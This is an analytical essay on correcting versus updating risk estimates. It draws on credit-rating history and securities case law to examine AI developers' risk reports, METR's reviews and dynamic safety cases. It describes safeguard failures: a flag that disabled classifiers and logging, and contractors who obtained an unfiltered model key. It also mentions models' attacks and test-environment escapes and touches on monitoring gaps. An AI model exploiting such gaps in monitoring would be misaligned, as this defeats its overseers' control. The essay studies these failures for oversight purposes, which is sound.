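When the committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008, it cited market conditions that had arisen since its vote and did not mention the error. It therefore presented a correction as an update, and the difference between the two also matters in law. The *Financial Times* revealed the error on May 20. Moody's published the results of its investigation on July 1, a year and a half after the analyst discovered the error, and dismissed three managers.

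SEC staff had recommended a civil case (Fortune, 2010), but the commission published a report of its investigation instead. The SEC concluded that the committee had broken Moody's own rules, which allowed only analytical factors to affect a rating, and that its members had believed nobody would detect what they did. Moody's had described those rules in its application to register with the SEC in June 2007, two months after the vote. The SEC did not pursue a fraud case because it was unsure that US courts had jurisdiction over a committee that met in France and the UK about notes sold in Europe. It warned agencies that a new law had since settled that question.

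After February 12, Moody's had a corrected model but still had eleven ratings from the faulty one, and outsiders could not have known this. Later US and EU rules would have required it to publish the error and reconsider the ratings. Rules have not ended problems with models at Moody's, however. In 2018, it settled SEC allegations about weak controls over models it had used for mortgage securities from 2010 to 2013, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Charges Rating Agency With Internal Controls Failures And Ratings Symbols Deficiencies* (2018).

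### Stable ratings and prompt ones

A rating agency has good reasons not to change a rating every time an estimate moves. Suppose it puts borrowers with a yearly default risk below 1% in category A and the rest in B. Its estimates for one steady borrower are 0.9%, 1.1% and 0.9% at successive reviews. If the agency follows each estimate, it changes the rating twice even though the borrower's risk hasn't changed. It can avoid this by waiting until an estimate crosses the line by 0.2 percentage points, but then it will also leave a borrower in A whose true risk has risen to 1.15%.

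Needless changes to a rating are costly because other people's decisions depend on it. An investment fund that may hold only highly rated bonds might have to sell after a downgrade, even at a bad price. The European Union has been trying to reduce this "mechanistic reliance" on ratings in its own laws.

S&P's experience also supports caution. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that after S&P revised its insurance criteria that year, it left more than 91% of its ratings unchanged, raised 7% and lowered 2%. Before the 2023 revision, S&P expected that up to 30% of insurers could get a different score for capital and earnings, but that only about 10% of ratings would change, because other parts of the assessment would limit the effect. On those estimates, an agency that acted on the new scores immediately would have changed many ratings that a full review would leave alone.

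The argument for prompt changes is that people keep relying on a rating until the agency changes it. The committee at Moody's worried about investors who had relied on the original ratings, but staying silent didn't make their notes safer and kept them from deciding whether to sell. It also misled anyone who bought the notes in the meantime. Stability is a reason to wait when an agency doesn't yet know whether a change is real. The committee already knew about the error and its approximate size, so waiting mainly protected Moody's. One scandal doesn't establish how often agencies delay for bad reasons, but it shows that outsiders may have trouble telling whether an unchanged rating is still accurate or has been neglected.

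Through the UCO label, investors learn of a possible problem months before the review ends, so an agency can share information promptly and still take its time over ratings. The EU's rules for rating governments use a calendar for a similar purpose. Each December, an agency names the Fridays in the coming year on which it will publish these ratings, with at most three dates for ratings nobody requested. It may depart from the calendar if its other legal duties require it, but it must explain why.

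The case for changing ratings promptly is stronger for AI risk than for credit. Few people have to sell anything when a company's risk rating moves from "very low" to "low", and AI models change faster than most borrowers do. The main drawback of changing a rating too early is probably that readers stop paying attention after several reversals, and a dated notice that the rating is under review would largely prevent this.

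### How far the comparison holds

Rating agencies can check their ratings against actual defaults. The EU requires them to test their methods on historical data and to publish the default rate for each rating category every six months. If borrowers rated AA kept defaulting more often than those rated A, anyone could see from the published rates that something was wrong with the ratings. Companies that rate the risk of an AI catastrophe have no similar record of outcomes to check against.

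EU law also requires an agency to state prominently when a rating relies on limited historical data. If a lack of reliable data raises serious doubts about whether the agency can give a credible rating, it must not issue one. Applied to AI, this ban would probably prevent companies from publishing any rating of catastrophic risk. That seems a bad outcome, since companies would keep using their models and the public would lose the analysis as well as the rating. The requirement to disclose limited data prominently would be worth copying, though.

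CPDOs are a closer parallel to AI than ordinary bonds. Within months, Moody's built a model for a new product with no record of defaults and gave it the top rating. Nobody noticed an error of up to 3.5 notches until another firm's model produced a different result. This is a strong argument for having a second group estimate AI risks separately, with its own method. For the worst risks, such a comparison may be the only way to find a mistake in time.

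Borrowers often pay the agencies that rate them, and Rule 17g-7 requires the agencies to disclose this. An AI developer that rates its own models has a worse conflict of interest, because it also sells them. Outside reviewers would help, but having someone other than the developer pay them would solve only part of the problem. A reviewer who has made an embarrassing mistake still has a motive to protect their reputation, as the committee at Moody's did by the SEC's account.

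In both credit rating and AI safety, the amount of risk that a level on an ordinal scale stands for can drift. Fitch Ratings warns that a rating on one of its national scales, which compare borrowers within a single country, does not stand for a fixed default risk over time. The meaning of Anthropic's "very low" also changed between earlier Claude models and Claude Mythos Preview. Drift does less harm in credit, because an investor choosing between two bonds mainly needs to know which is safer. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model has to know whether the risk is acceptable, and a ranking of models is not enough for that because it would stay the same if the risk from every model grew tenfold.

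## Updating an estimate and correcting one

When Moody's downgraded its CPDO ratings, it blamed the market, so investors could not learn from the downgrades that the ratings had been too high from the start. An owner updates an estimate when the evidence or the circumstances have changed, and corrects it when it was wrong on the facts as of its own date. A restatement is a correction in which the owner also publishes a new estimate for that earlier date.

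In the invented hacking panel, the median was 2% in March 2025 and 6% in June 2026. Suppose the organisers find in the meantime that they copied several answers wrongly, and that the first median should have been 4%. A changelog entry such as "estimate raised from 2% to 6%" would be accurate about the published figures, but it would merge two changes:

*6 / 2 = (4 / 2) × (6 / 4), or 3 = 2 × 1.5*

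Readers would think that the specialists' estimate had tripled from 2% to 6%, when it had risen by half, from 4% to 6%. The developer that cited 2% in its February 2026 safety case has to reconsider its decision using 4%, the correct figure at the time. The 6% is relevant only to what the developer does from June on. The copying error is also a reason to check the organisers' other figures, whereas a change of opinion among the panellists is not.

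Updating is harder to distinguish from correcting when new evidence concerns an old situation. One test is whether the estimators treated the point as uncertain or took it for granted. If they allowed a 20% chance that a safeguard would fail and it then fails, they have a reason to update but made no mistake. If they assumed the safeguard was running when somebody had already switched it off, the estimate was wrong on the day they made it, even if they couldn't have known. US accounting standards make a similar distinction. A company restates old accounts if it overlooked or misused facts that existed when it prepared them, but if new information leads it to revise an estimate, it applies the revision only from then on.

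### What companies owe investors

US courts have had to distinguish corrections from updates because investors sue companies over statements that have become outdated. In *Backman v. Polaroid* (1990), shareholders complained that Polaroid had told them too little about the failure of Polavision, its instant home-movie system. Polaroid had truthfully reported that the product was costing far more than it earned. The federal appeals court in Boston overturned a jury verdict for the shareholders. The judges thought it obvious that a company must correct a statement once it learns the statement was misleading when made. If the statement was true when made, the company has to say more only in special circumstances, where the statement clearly concerns the future and people are likely to keep relying on it.

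The appeals court in Chicago went further in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a case about an engine maker's statements on its warranty costs. The court explained that a company must correct a statement about past facts within a reasonable time if it had believed the statement but later discovers that it was untrue. But the court refused to recognise any duty to update a forecast that later events prove wrong, because the legal test is whether the forecast was reasonable when the company made it.

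*Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), from the same court, has the clearest dates. Abbott filed its annual report on March 9, 1999. On March 17 the US drug regulator sent it a letter threatening action over its quality control, and Abbott eventually paid $100 million. Investors argued that the company should have revised the annual report. The court replied that Abbott could correct only what had been incorrect on March 9, when the letter had not yet been written. US law requires companies to report periodically, not continuously.

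Other courts do recognise a duty to update. In *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997), the food company had given investors a guideline for how much debt it would carry, then arranged to buy the drinks company Snapple, a purchase that would raise its debt well above that level. The appeals court in Philadelphia let the claim go ahead because a jury could find that Quaker should have told investors the guideline no longer held. Investors were still using Quaker's guideline when the company abandoned it, whereas Abbott's annual report described a past situation.

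Companies often add that a forecast "speaks only as of its date" and that they don't undertake to update it. The phrase is a warning not to treat an old forecast as current, and a company can reasonably use it to decline a duty to update, but it doesn't excuse an error in the original figure. If the panel's median in March 2025 was really 4%, then the reported 2% was already wrong on that date, which is the only date the organisers vouched for.

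These cases concern fraud claims by investors, so they set a minimum, not a standard of good practice. Still, the distinction between updating and correcting suits AI risk reports. A developer that reports every few months can leave most new developments for the next report, but it should correct errors as soon as it understands them. If it removes a safeguard it has told people is in place, the reasoning in *Quaker Oats* suggests that it should also disclose this without waiting for the next report, because people will go on relying on the old statement until the developer tells them otherwise.

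### The restated February rating

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The rating concerned individuals or small groups with limited resources who might use an AI model to obtain them. To prevent this, Anthropic equipped Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, with classifiers, which are separate AI filters that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its safeguards.

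Anthropic uses human feedback platforms, on which contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web, citing the August document, reports that the classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors rather than Anthropic had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker.

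The cause was a flag meant for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so finding suspicious conversations later required going back to the raw transcripts. In a footnote, Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. A job as a red-teamer, whose work is to provoke harmful answers, would have been enough.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

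This is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the red-teaming. If none of 30 random transcripts is concerning, nearly a tenth of the group, or more than 30 transcripts, could still be concerning at the 95% confidence level. An attacker who had taken a job as a red-teamer, as in Anthropic's footnote, would have left transcripts in this group. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

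Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and, in its view, an attacker would need sustained help over weeks. Mowshowitz is less sure that short conversations are harmless, since an attacker stuck on one problem might need only one answer.

In the restatement, Anthropic explains that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now assesses the risk its models posed in February as "low". Anthropic thinks this gap probably did no harm, so the higher rating seems to depend largely on what else might be wrong. The company says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

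An estimate of past risk has to leave out the outcome. Otherwise every past risk would be either 0% or 100%, and a driver who ran a red light without hitting anyone would have taken no risk. So although nobody seems to have misused the models, that doesn't show the first rating was right. Anthropic had to redo the February estimate using the true state of its safeguards, and it was right not to give itself credit for an apparently lucky outcome.

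In April 2026, following an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed another failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to Anthropic's models. The key had worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. By this account, the contractors used the key after the February report came out, so their misuse is a reason to update the rating for the following months but not to restate the February rating.

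### Different changes under the same words

Anthropic also rated the risk from known weapons as "low" as of July 15, the August report's coverage date. In the ratings as first published, this risk rose between February and July. With the restated February rating, it was "low" on both dates, and one part of the risk had fallen because Anthropic closed the gap in April.

The misalignment rating changed in the same way in the same document, but that change was an update, and Anthropic did not restate the February rating. The two kinds of change are easy to confuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, counts both among the risks that "moved up in severity", even though it recognises the change to the weapons rating as a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

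| Risk | February report | August report | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (in February, "sabotage") | Very low but not negligible | Low | Update |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, for both February and July | Restatement of February, and a new rating for July |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Same rating, but a new policy threshold |
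| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence | Hard to tell |

The last two rows show other things that a list of ratings can hide. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to be whether a model could "significantly help" attackers. It is now whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. A reader who sees only the unchanged rating would miss the change in what Anthropic is testing for.

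The security blog describes the risk rating for automated research as staying at "low", although the summary of Anthropic's February report gives it as "very low". This may not be a careless error, because the body of the report also calls the risk "low for the time being". Even an attentive reader can't be certain whether Anthropic raised the rating or had used the two phrases interchangeably.

Few people would have come across the restatement by accident. According to Mowshowitz, it is in section 4.6.1 of a 186-page document. Most news coverage led with misalignment. The introduction to Anthropic's August report has a section on changes to the company's policy since the previous report, but no separate section for corrections to that report.

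Corrections can be easy to miss in a changelog, as in Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publication, the company added four entries to the update's changelog. One "clarifies" that red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system, and another records the addition of page numbers. Testing one component is weaker evidence than testing the whole system, so the first of these entries corrects a claim that supported the safety argument. The changelog doesn't record whether anyone reconsidered the "very low" rating as a result.

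Mowshowitz also argues that if Anthropic got February's weapons rating wrong, there may be other errors, which makes it harder to accept the company's view that its arguments on misalignment probably still support "very low". This inference is fair, but only because Anthropic was correcting the earlier rating. If it had raised the rating because a new model knew more biology, the change would have given no reason to distrust its other ratings.

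### METR's two reviews

METR accepted the February report's "very low" rating for automated research and development but rejected the evidence for it, mainly the survey of 16 staff. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

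If all 16 staff had believed the chance was 30%, each would have chosen "unlikely". Anthropic could then have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, and readers would have seen a "very low" rating for something the staff considered quite possible.

Five survey participants first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up only with those five before writing that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also thought that the survey's title and framing could have led staff to understate what the model could do.

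METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on April 27. The original covers the February report as it stood that day, and the updated version covers the report as METR expected it to read after Anthropic's revisions. METR removed two objections from the updated version, the one about the missing answer and a minor one about Anthropic leaving out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements. It kept its other criticisms and its verdict. An appendix lists the differences.

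METR (2026) recommends the original version to readers, which seems right because the updated version evaluates a text that Anthropic had not yet published. METR promised another version if the published changes differed in a way that affected its opinions. In March, METR (2026) explained that it had also written two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one of the February 11 text and one of a revised text it received on March 3, before its publication.

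On the February evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. But by late April, METR had tested Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low.

The later evidence supports what Anthropic claimed in February because it concerns the same model. If people couldn't get Opus 4.6 to automate research in April, after months of practice, they almost certainly couldn't have done so in February. But the evidence doesn't show that Anthropic's method was sound. An event with a 30% chance fails to happen 70% of the time, and the survey could have produced the same "very low" estimate whether the chance was 30% or 1%. If Anthropic used the same questions for a stronger model, the good result for Opus 4.6 would be no reason to trust the answers. METR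 says its conclusion doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's staff may have had better grounds in February than is apparent from their report, because Anthropic had more evidence than it published. It gave METR benchmark results, examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used the model. METR found this evidence meaningful, though not sufficient without outside evidence. However, METR was uncertain whether ruling out full automation is enough to call the risk low, because an AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction could still speed up progress dramatically.

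The survey summary should be corrected for the miscounted answer. The rating doesn't need to be restated, because METR found nothing to show that it was wrong for February. But the evidence for it has changed, so anyone who cites the rating today should credit METR's tests and the months of public use instead of the survey, and should date that evidence April 27, not February.

### Keeping the text that was wrong

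METR's original review quotes the sentence in which Anthropic claimed that no participant thought the model met the threshold. If Anthropic replaced the report with a corrected file, readers of the review would not find that sentence and might conclude that METR had misquoted the report. Readers of the restated weapons rating would also need the original text, because only it shows that Anthropic listed vetting of exempt users among its safeguards, which is why the omission of the feedback platforms is so serious.

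People also need the old text to judge old decisions. An official who relied on a rating of "very low" in March 2026 acted on the best rating available, but a later investigator who finds only the revised rating of "low" could blame the official unfairly. A developer that can delete its mistakes will also seem to have a better forecasting record than it has.

Anthropic's website already lists past versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy with their effective dates, many of them with a redline, a copy that marks what changed. Anthropic has also promised to log each change on that page and in the policy itself. Doing the same for risk reports would be no harder.

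If the outdated version stays online, people will find it through a search engine or an old link and take it for the current one. Someone who opens only the February report sees "very low but not negligible" in its summary table. Deleting the report would prevent this but lose the benefits described above. A notice beside the rating would work better: "Restated as 'low' on August 14, 2026, because this assessment omitted the human feedback platforms." If the old text contains something dangerous, such as a way to evade the filters, the developer can remove that passage, mark where it was, and state when and why it was removed.

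### Who should hear of a correction

When a company listed in the US concludes that investors should no longer rely on its past accounts because of an error, it generally has to announce this within four business days, even if it hasn't finished the corrected accounts. Anthropic closed the gap in its filters in April and published the restatement on August 14, about four months later. Some of that delay was reasonable, since Anthropic had to search a huge number of conversations to learn how serious the gap was. But it could have told readers much sooner that the February rating had left something out and was under review.

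A correction should reach at least the people who received the original. For the February report, these include Anthropic's board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, outside reviewers and any authority that used the report. Other developers may also need to hear of it, because they could have made the same mistake. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly to prompt them to check. The company can't trace everyone who quoted the rating. This is another reason to put the notice on the old document, where people who return to it will see the correction.

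The owner of an estimate often can't guess who depends on it. In a footnote to its updated review, METR says that it didn't examine the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and that they might show the risk from automation in those fields to be very low. Anthropic has since restated the rating in one of those sections because filters were missing, not because the model was more capable. METR's conclusion about automated research therefore probably stands, but to decide that, METR needs to know that the rating was restated and why.

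## How a changed estimate affects the rest of a safety case

A safety case can contain dozens of estimates, many of which support other claims in the same document. When one estimate changes, somebody has to work out which claims depend on it. Without a record of those connections, they have to reread the whole case, and a developer in a hurry to release its next model may skip this step.

### From the evidence to the top-level claim

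The main conclusion of a safety case is its top-level claim, for example that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Sub-claims support it, and evidence such as test results and expert forecasts supports the sub-claims. The safety case also depends on assumptions, for instance that the filters that were tested are the ones running.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through part of a template for a cyber safety case. One branch deals with kinds of attack that nobody has seen before. A developer can't test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it argues instead that it would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support this:

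- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

The three limits add up to exactly seven days, so if detection takes three days, the total is nine and the seven-day claim is false, even though the other two sub-claims haven't changed. The UK AI Security Institute took about three days to notice its agents' attacks in July 2026, and Anthropic took months to find some of its models' attacks. Both organisations had full records of the models involved, which they would not have for a stranger's attack. Any developer with a safety case built on this template had good reason to reopen it that summer.

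Prompt updating is itself one of the sub-claims. A developer that revises its safety case every few months can't use this argument at all.

It also helps to state in advance what would make a safety case lapse. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to justify how long the case would stay valid and to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Their main worry was that some of the missing abilities also make a model more useful, so DeepMind is working to add them.

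### Connecting claims to measurements

Safety engineers have complained about safety case "shelf-ware" since at least 2008, as Feakins and colleagues point out. A dynamic safety case is supposed to stay in use because it links its claims to ongoing measurements. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed a Dynamic Safety Case Management System, which revises a case semi-automatically as the AI system changes, and demonstrated it on a cyber template. The management system links claims to live measurements through "checkable safety arguments" and safety performance indicators, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

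UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a measured quantity with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which count things that have already gone wrong, from leading indicators, which warn of a serious loss before it happens. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. An AI developer could count its models' escapes from test environments as a lagging indicator and the escape attempts that its safeguards blocked as a leading one.

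The most detailed account of the mechanics comes from aviation. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, build on their own earlier proposal for dynamic safety cases. For an AI developer, the procedure would look roughly like this:

1. **Link.** The developer connects each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it, and attaches indicators to the claims that measurements could disprove.
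2. **Measure.** Software collects new results, recalculates the indicators and compares them with their thresholds.
3. **Propagate.** The software feeds the new values into the risk model and recalculates the risks higher up.
4. **Check consistency.** Every measurable statement in the argument should have an indicator, and every indicator should have a place in the argument.
5. **Alert.** The software highlights each indicator that has crossed its threshold. It may make some changes itself, and it turns the rest into tasks for people.

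Denney and Pai give the example of an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. A safeguard should disconnect the camera system if it becomes unreliable. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 development tests, or 75%. Its indicator allows two failures in ten uses of the runway, but in service it fails in four of ten. The combined results are 30 successes in 42, or about 71%. Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are hard to see, from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes, the probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000.

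The risk is now about 1.5 times the approved level. The indicator has already crossed its threshold, but the risk category is still "low", so anyone who follows only the category will miss the change. In the next step of the example, the operators also delay emergency braking to get more aircraft through. The probability rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and above the permitted maximum. This may happen before any aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this practical drift, where people relax one safeguard after another because nothing has gone wrong so far.

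After an indicator crosses its threshold, Ratiu and colleagues want engineers to find the cause and then respond in proportion to the increase in risk. For driverless cars, this could mean lowering their speed, restricting where they may go or, in the extreme case, taking the whole fleet off the road. An AI developer could similarly tighten its filters, limit who may use a model, or withdraw it.

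A claim can be false even while its indicator stays within its threshold. Over eleven months, Anthropic's safety filters missed 133 million exchanges because of a flag that also switched off logging. An indicator calculated from the filters' logs would probably have looked perfect throughout, since those exchanges were never logged. Comparing the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the filters checked would have exposed the gap. For such cases, Ratiu and colleagues suggest a second layer of monitoring to look for losses that occurred when no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold.

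### Keeping a case valid through updates

Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for AI systems that change continually. The developer claims that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." To support this, it shows that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the performance indicators remain within limits set beforehand. It also records who approved the revised safety case. The evidence must have timestamps and be automatically traceable to earlier versions.

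Timestamps let a reader see whether a test result is older than the model it is supposed to describe. Traceability is most useful when a result later turns out to be wrong, because the developer can then find every version of the case that relied on it. But some developers build on another company's model, which that company may change without notice, and they can't record the date of a change they don't know about.

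Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual rise in risk. If each of ten updates raises a risk by 5%, which is too little for the tests to detect, every update passes but the risk ends up 63% higher. Comparing each version with the originally approved one as well, as Denney and Pai do, would reveal the increase. Small tests make the problem worse because even a large difference will rarely be statistically significant.

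### How doubts add up

A safety case can be wrong even if every claim in it is probably right. Barrett and colleagues explain two ways of calculating confidence in a higher claim from confidence in the claims below it. The product method multiplies them, assuming that the claims are independent and that all of them are needed. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%:

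*product: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

*sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]*

The seven-day argument has seven components: the evidence for each of the three sub-claims, the reasons for thinking that the evidence supports each one, and the reasons for thinking that the sub-claims together are enough. For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component by either method. If one estimate then goes out of date and confidence in its component falls to 80%, confidence in the claim falls to about 77% by the product method and 76% by the sum of doubts. Barrett and colleagues also try lower figures, with confidence of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence for the three sub-claims. The product method then gives about 20%, and the sum of doubts gives zero.

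Confidence in a claim is different from the probability of harm. Barrett and colleagues illustrate confidence with a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are right 19 times out of 20. When the forecaster predicts sun, confidence in the forecast is 95%. If confidence in a safety claim drops to 20%, the argument gives little reason to believe the claim, but the claim may still be true. The drop doesn't mean that there is an 80% chance of a disaster.

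The calculation is also wrong when several claims depend on the same input. Suppose a developer has two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and only one needs to work. If they fail independently, both fail together 1% of the time. If both depend on a single setting, they could fail together as much as 10% of the time. Anthropic's flag was a setting of this kind. Recording which claims share an input is therefore useful even if a developer never calculates a confidence figure.

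Both methods also give a more thorough safety case a lower confidence figure. Adding a previously unstated assumption as a new claim with 98% confidence lowers the overall figure, although the system is no less safe than before. Confidence can therefore fall between versions because the evidence got worse or because the safety case was written more carefully, and a changelog should record which it was. Barrett and colleagues regard these figures as rough. The methods' developers recommend them mainly for less critical systems.

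Barrett and colleagues apply a stricter, non-numerical rule to unresolved doubts. Once someone raises a specific doubt about a claim, that claim and every claim above it, including the top-level claim, count as unsupported. They remain so until someone refutes the doubt, changes the case or the system to address it, or assesses the remaining risk and explicitly accepts it.

### A forecast whose condition came true

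In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported risk estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The experts also considered thirteen scenarios in which AI had particular abilities, including one where an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert estimated that the 2028 risk would be 1.5% if that happened by early 2026.

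Most participants didn't expect an AI model to match the best team until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched the best team as of April 2025, within months of the survey. By the winter of 2025–26, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were outperforming human experts on this test, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. So when the institute published the 0.3%, the condition for the higher estimate had already been met. The institute made this clear in its summary, but a writer looking for a baseline could easily copy the 0.3% alone.

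Suppose a developer had used the forecasts in a safety case before April 2025:

- **Top-level claim:** The risk of such an epidemic in 2028 is below 1%.
- **Evidence:** The median expert's estimate is 0.3%.
- **Assumption:** AI models will remain well short of the best virologists for several years.

At 0.3%, the risk is less than a third of the limit. In April 2025 the assumption fails, and the experts' estimate for that situation is 1.5%, which is 50% above the limit. Counting only the minimum of 100,000 deaths, the expected toll in 2028 rises from 300 to 1,500. This could happen without any change to the developer's model, because another company's model was enough to make the assumption false.

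It may seem that the developer could keep the 0.3% because the experts gave it as their overall estimate. But an overall estimate is an average of what would happen with and without the new ability:

*0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r*

Here *q* is the chance that AI reaches the virologists' level by early 2026, and *r* is the risk if it doesn't. An expert who put *q* at 5% would need *r* to be about 0.24%. Once AI has reached that level, *q* is 100%, and a consistent expert who has learned nothing else should say 1.5%. (Medians from a group of people need not fit the equation exactly.)

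But experts also learn other things that can change their estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later survey by the same institute, begun after August 2025, when o3 had been out for months. The 77 participants gave a median estimate of 0.3%, not 1.5%, for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

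This was a different panel, so the second figure is not an update of the first. The wider definition of the harm should have raised the estimate, if anything. The new panel included more generalist forecasters, but in the first study the generalists' answers had been similar to the experts'. Perhaps the first panel assumed that an AI model able to match top virologists would be formidable in every other way too, and the one that actually arrived was less impressive. People who estimate a conditional risk have to imagine a world in which the condition is met, and they can imagine it wrongly.

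The participants in the second survey also predicted the results of a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of 77 novices with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the core steps for producing a virus, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed. After learning the results, the 65 participants who answered again lowered their median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%.

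| Basis for the estimate | Risk in 2028 | Claim that it is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| First panel, overall estimate | 0.3% | Supported |
| First panel, if AI matches the best virologists | 1.5% | Fails |
| Second panel, before the trial results | 0.3% | Supported |
| Second panel, after the trial results | 0.2% | Supported |

The last two rows are less reassuring than they look. A quarter of the second panel initially put the risk at 1% or higher, and another quarter put it at 0.005% or lower. Only nine people in the trial succeeded, so the results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best. A developer citing the 0.2% in December 2026 would again be relying on an assumption about AI ability that may no longer hold.

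This time, though, the forecasters estimated in advance how they would respond to a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half of those with AI succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. A developer with a limit of 1% can therefore attach an indicator to its claim now and set the threshold between those two results. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also ties its estimate to measurable results. It puts the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist at 0.1%. That estimate rises to 0.6% if AI enables another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and a study of the rest of such an attack also finds a significant effect.

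A developer whose claim has failed can't replace the 1.5% in its safety case with the 0.4% from the 2025 study merely because it has good filters. The 0.4% is the median expert's estimate of the risk with strong safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza and the risk without safeguards is 1.25%. Those safeguards also include a legal requirement for companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders, which a single developer can't put in place by itself.

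The institute's more recent estimates are harder to quote without their conditions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050. The median expert gave a 1% chance if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. A developer who uses the 1% figure has to say that it assumes slow progress, and then knows which assumption to monitor.

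### Alerts and judgement

Automatic updating can hide the judgements behind an estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an attempt to build a model that immediately gives the risk for an AI system of any measured ability. The paper treats the link between ability and risk as too complex for a direct formula, so it relies on estimates from experts and language models. Once those estimates are in the model, anyone can enter a new test score and get a new risk figure without asking whether the experts would still stand by their answers.

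The epidemic forecasts show how this can go wrong. Software that stored the first panel's answers would have replaced 0.3% with 1.5% in April 2025, showing readers a fivefold increase that the second panel didn't endorse. If the software had left the 0.3% alone, it would have matched the second panel's number only by luck, because nobody had yet considered whether o3's result mattered.

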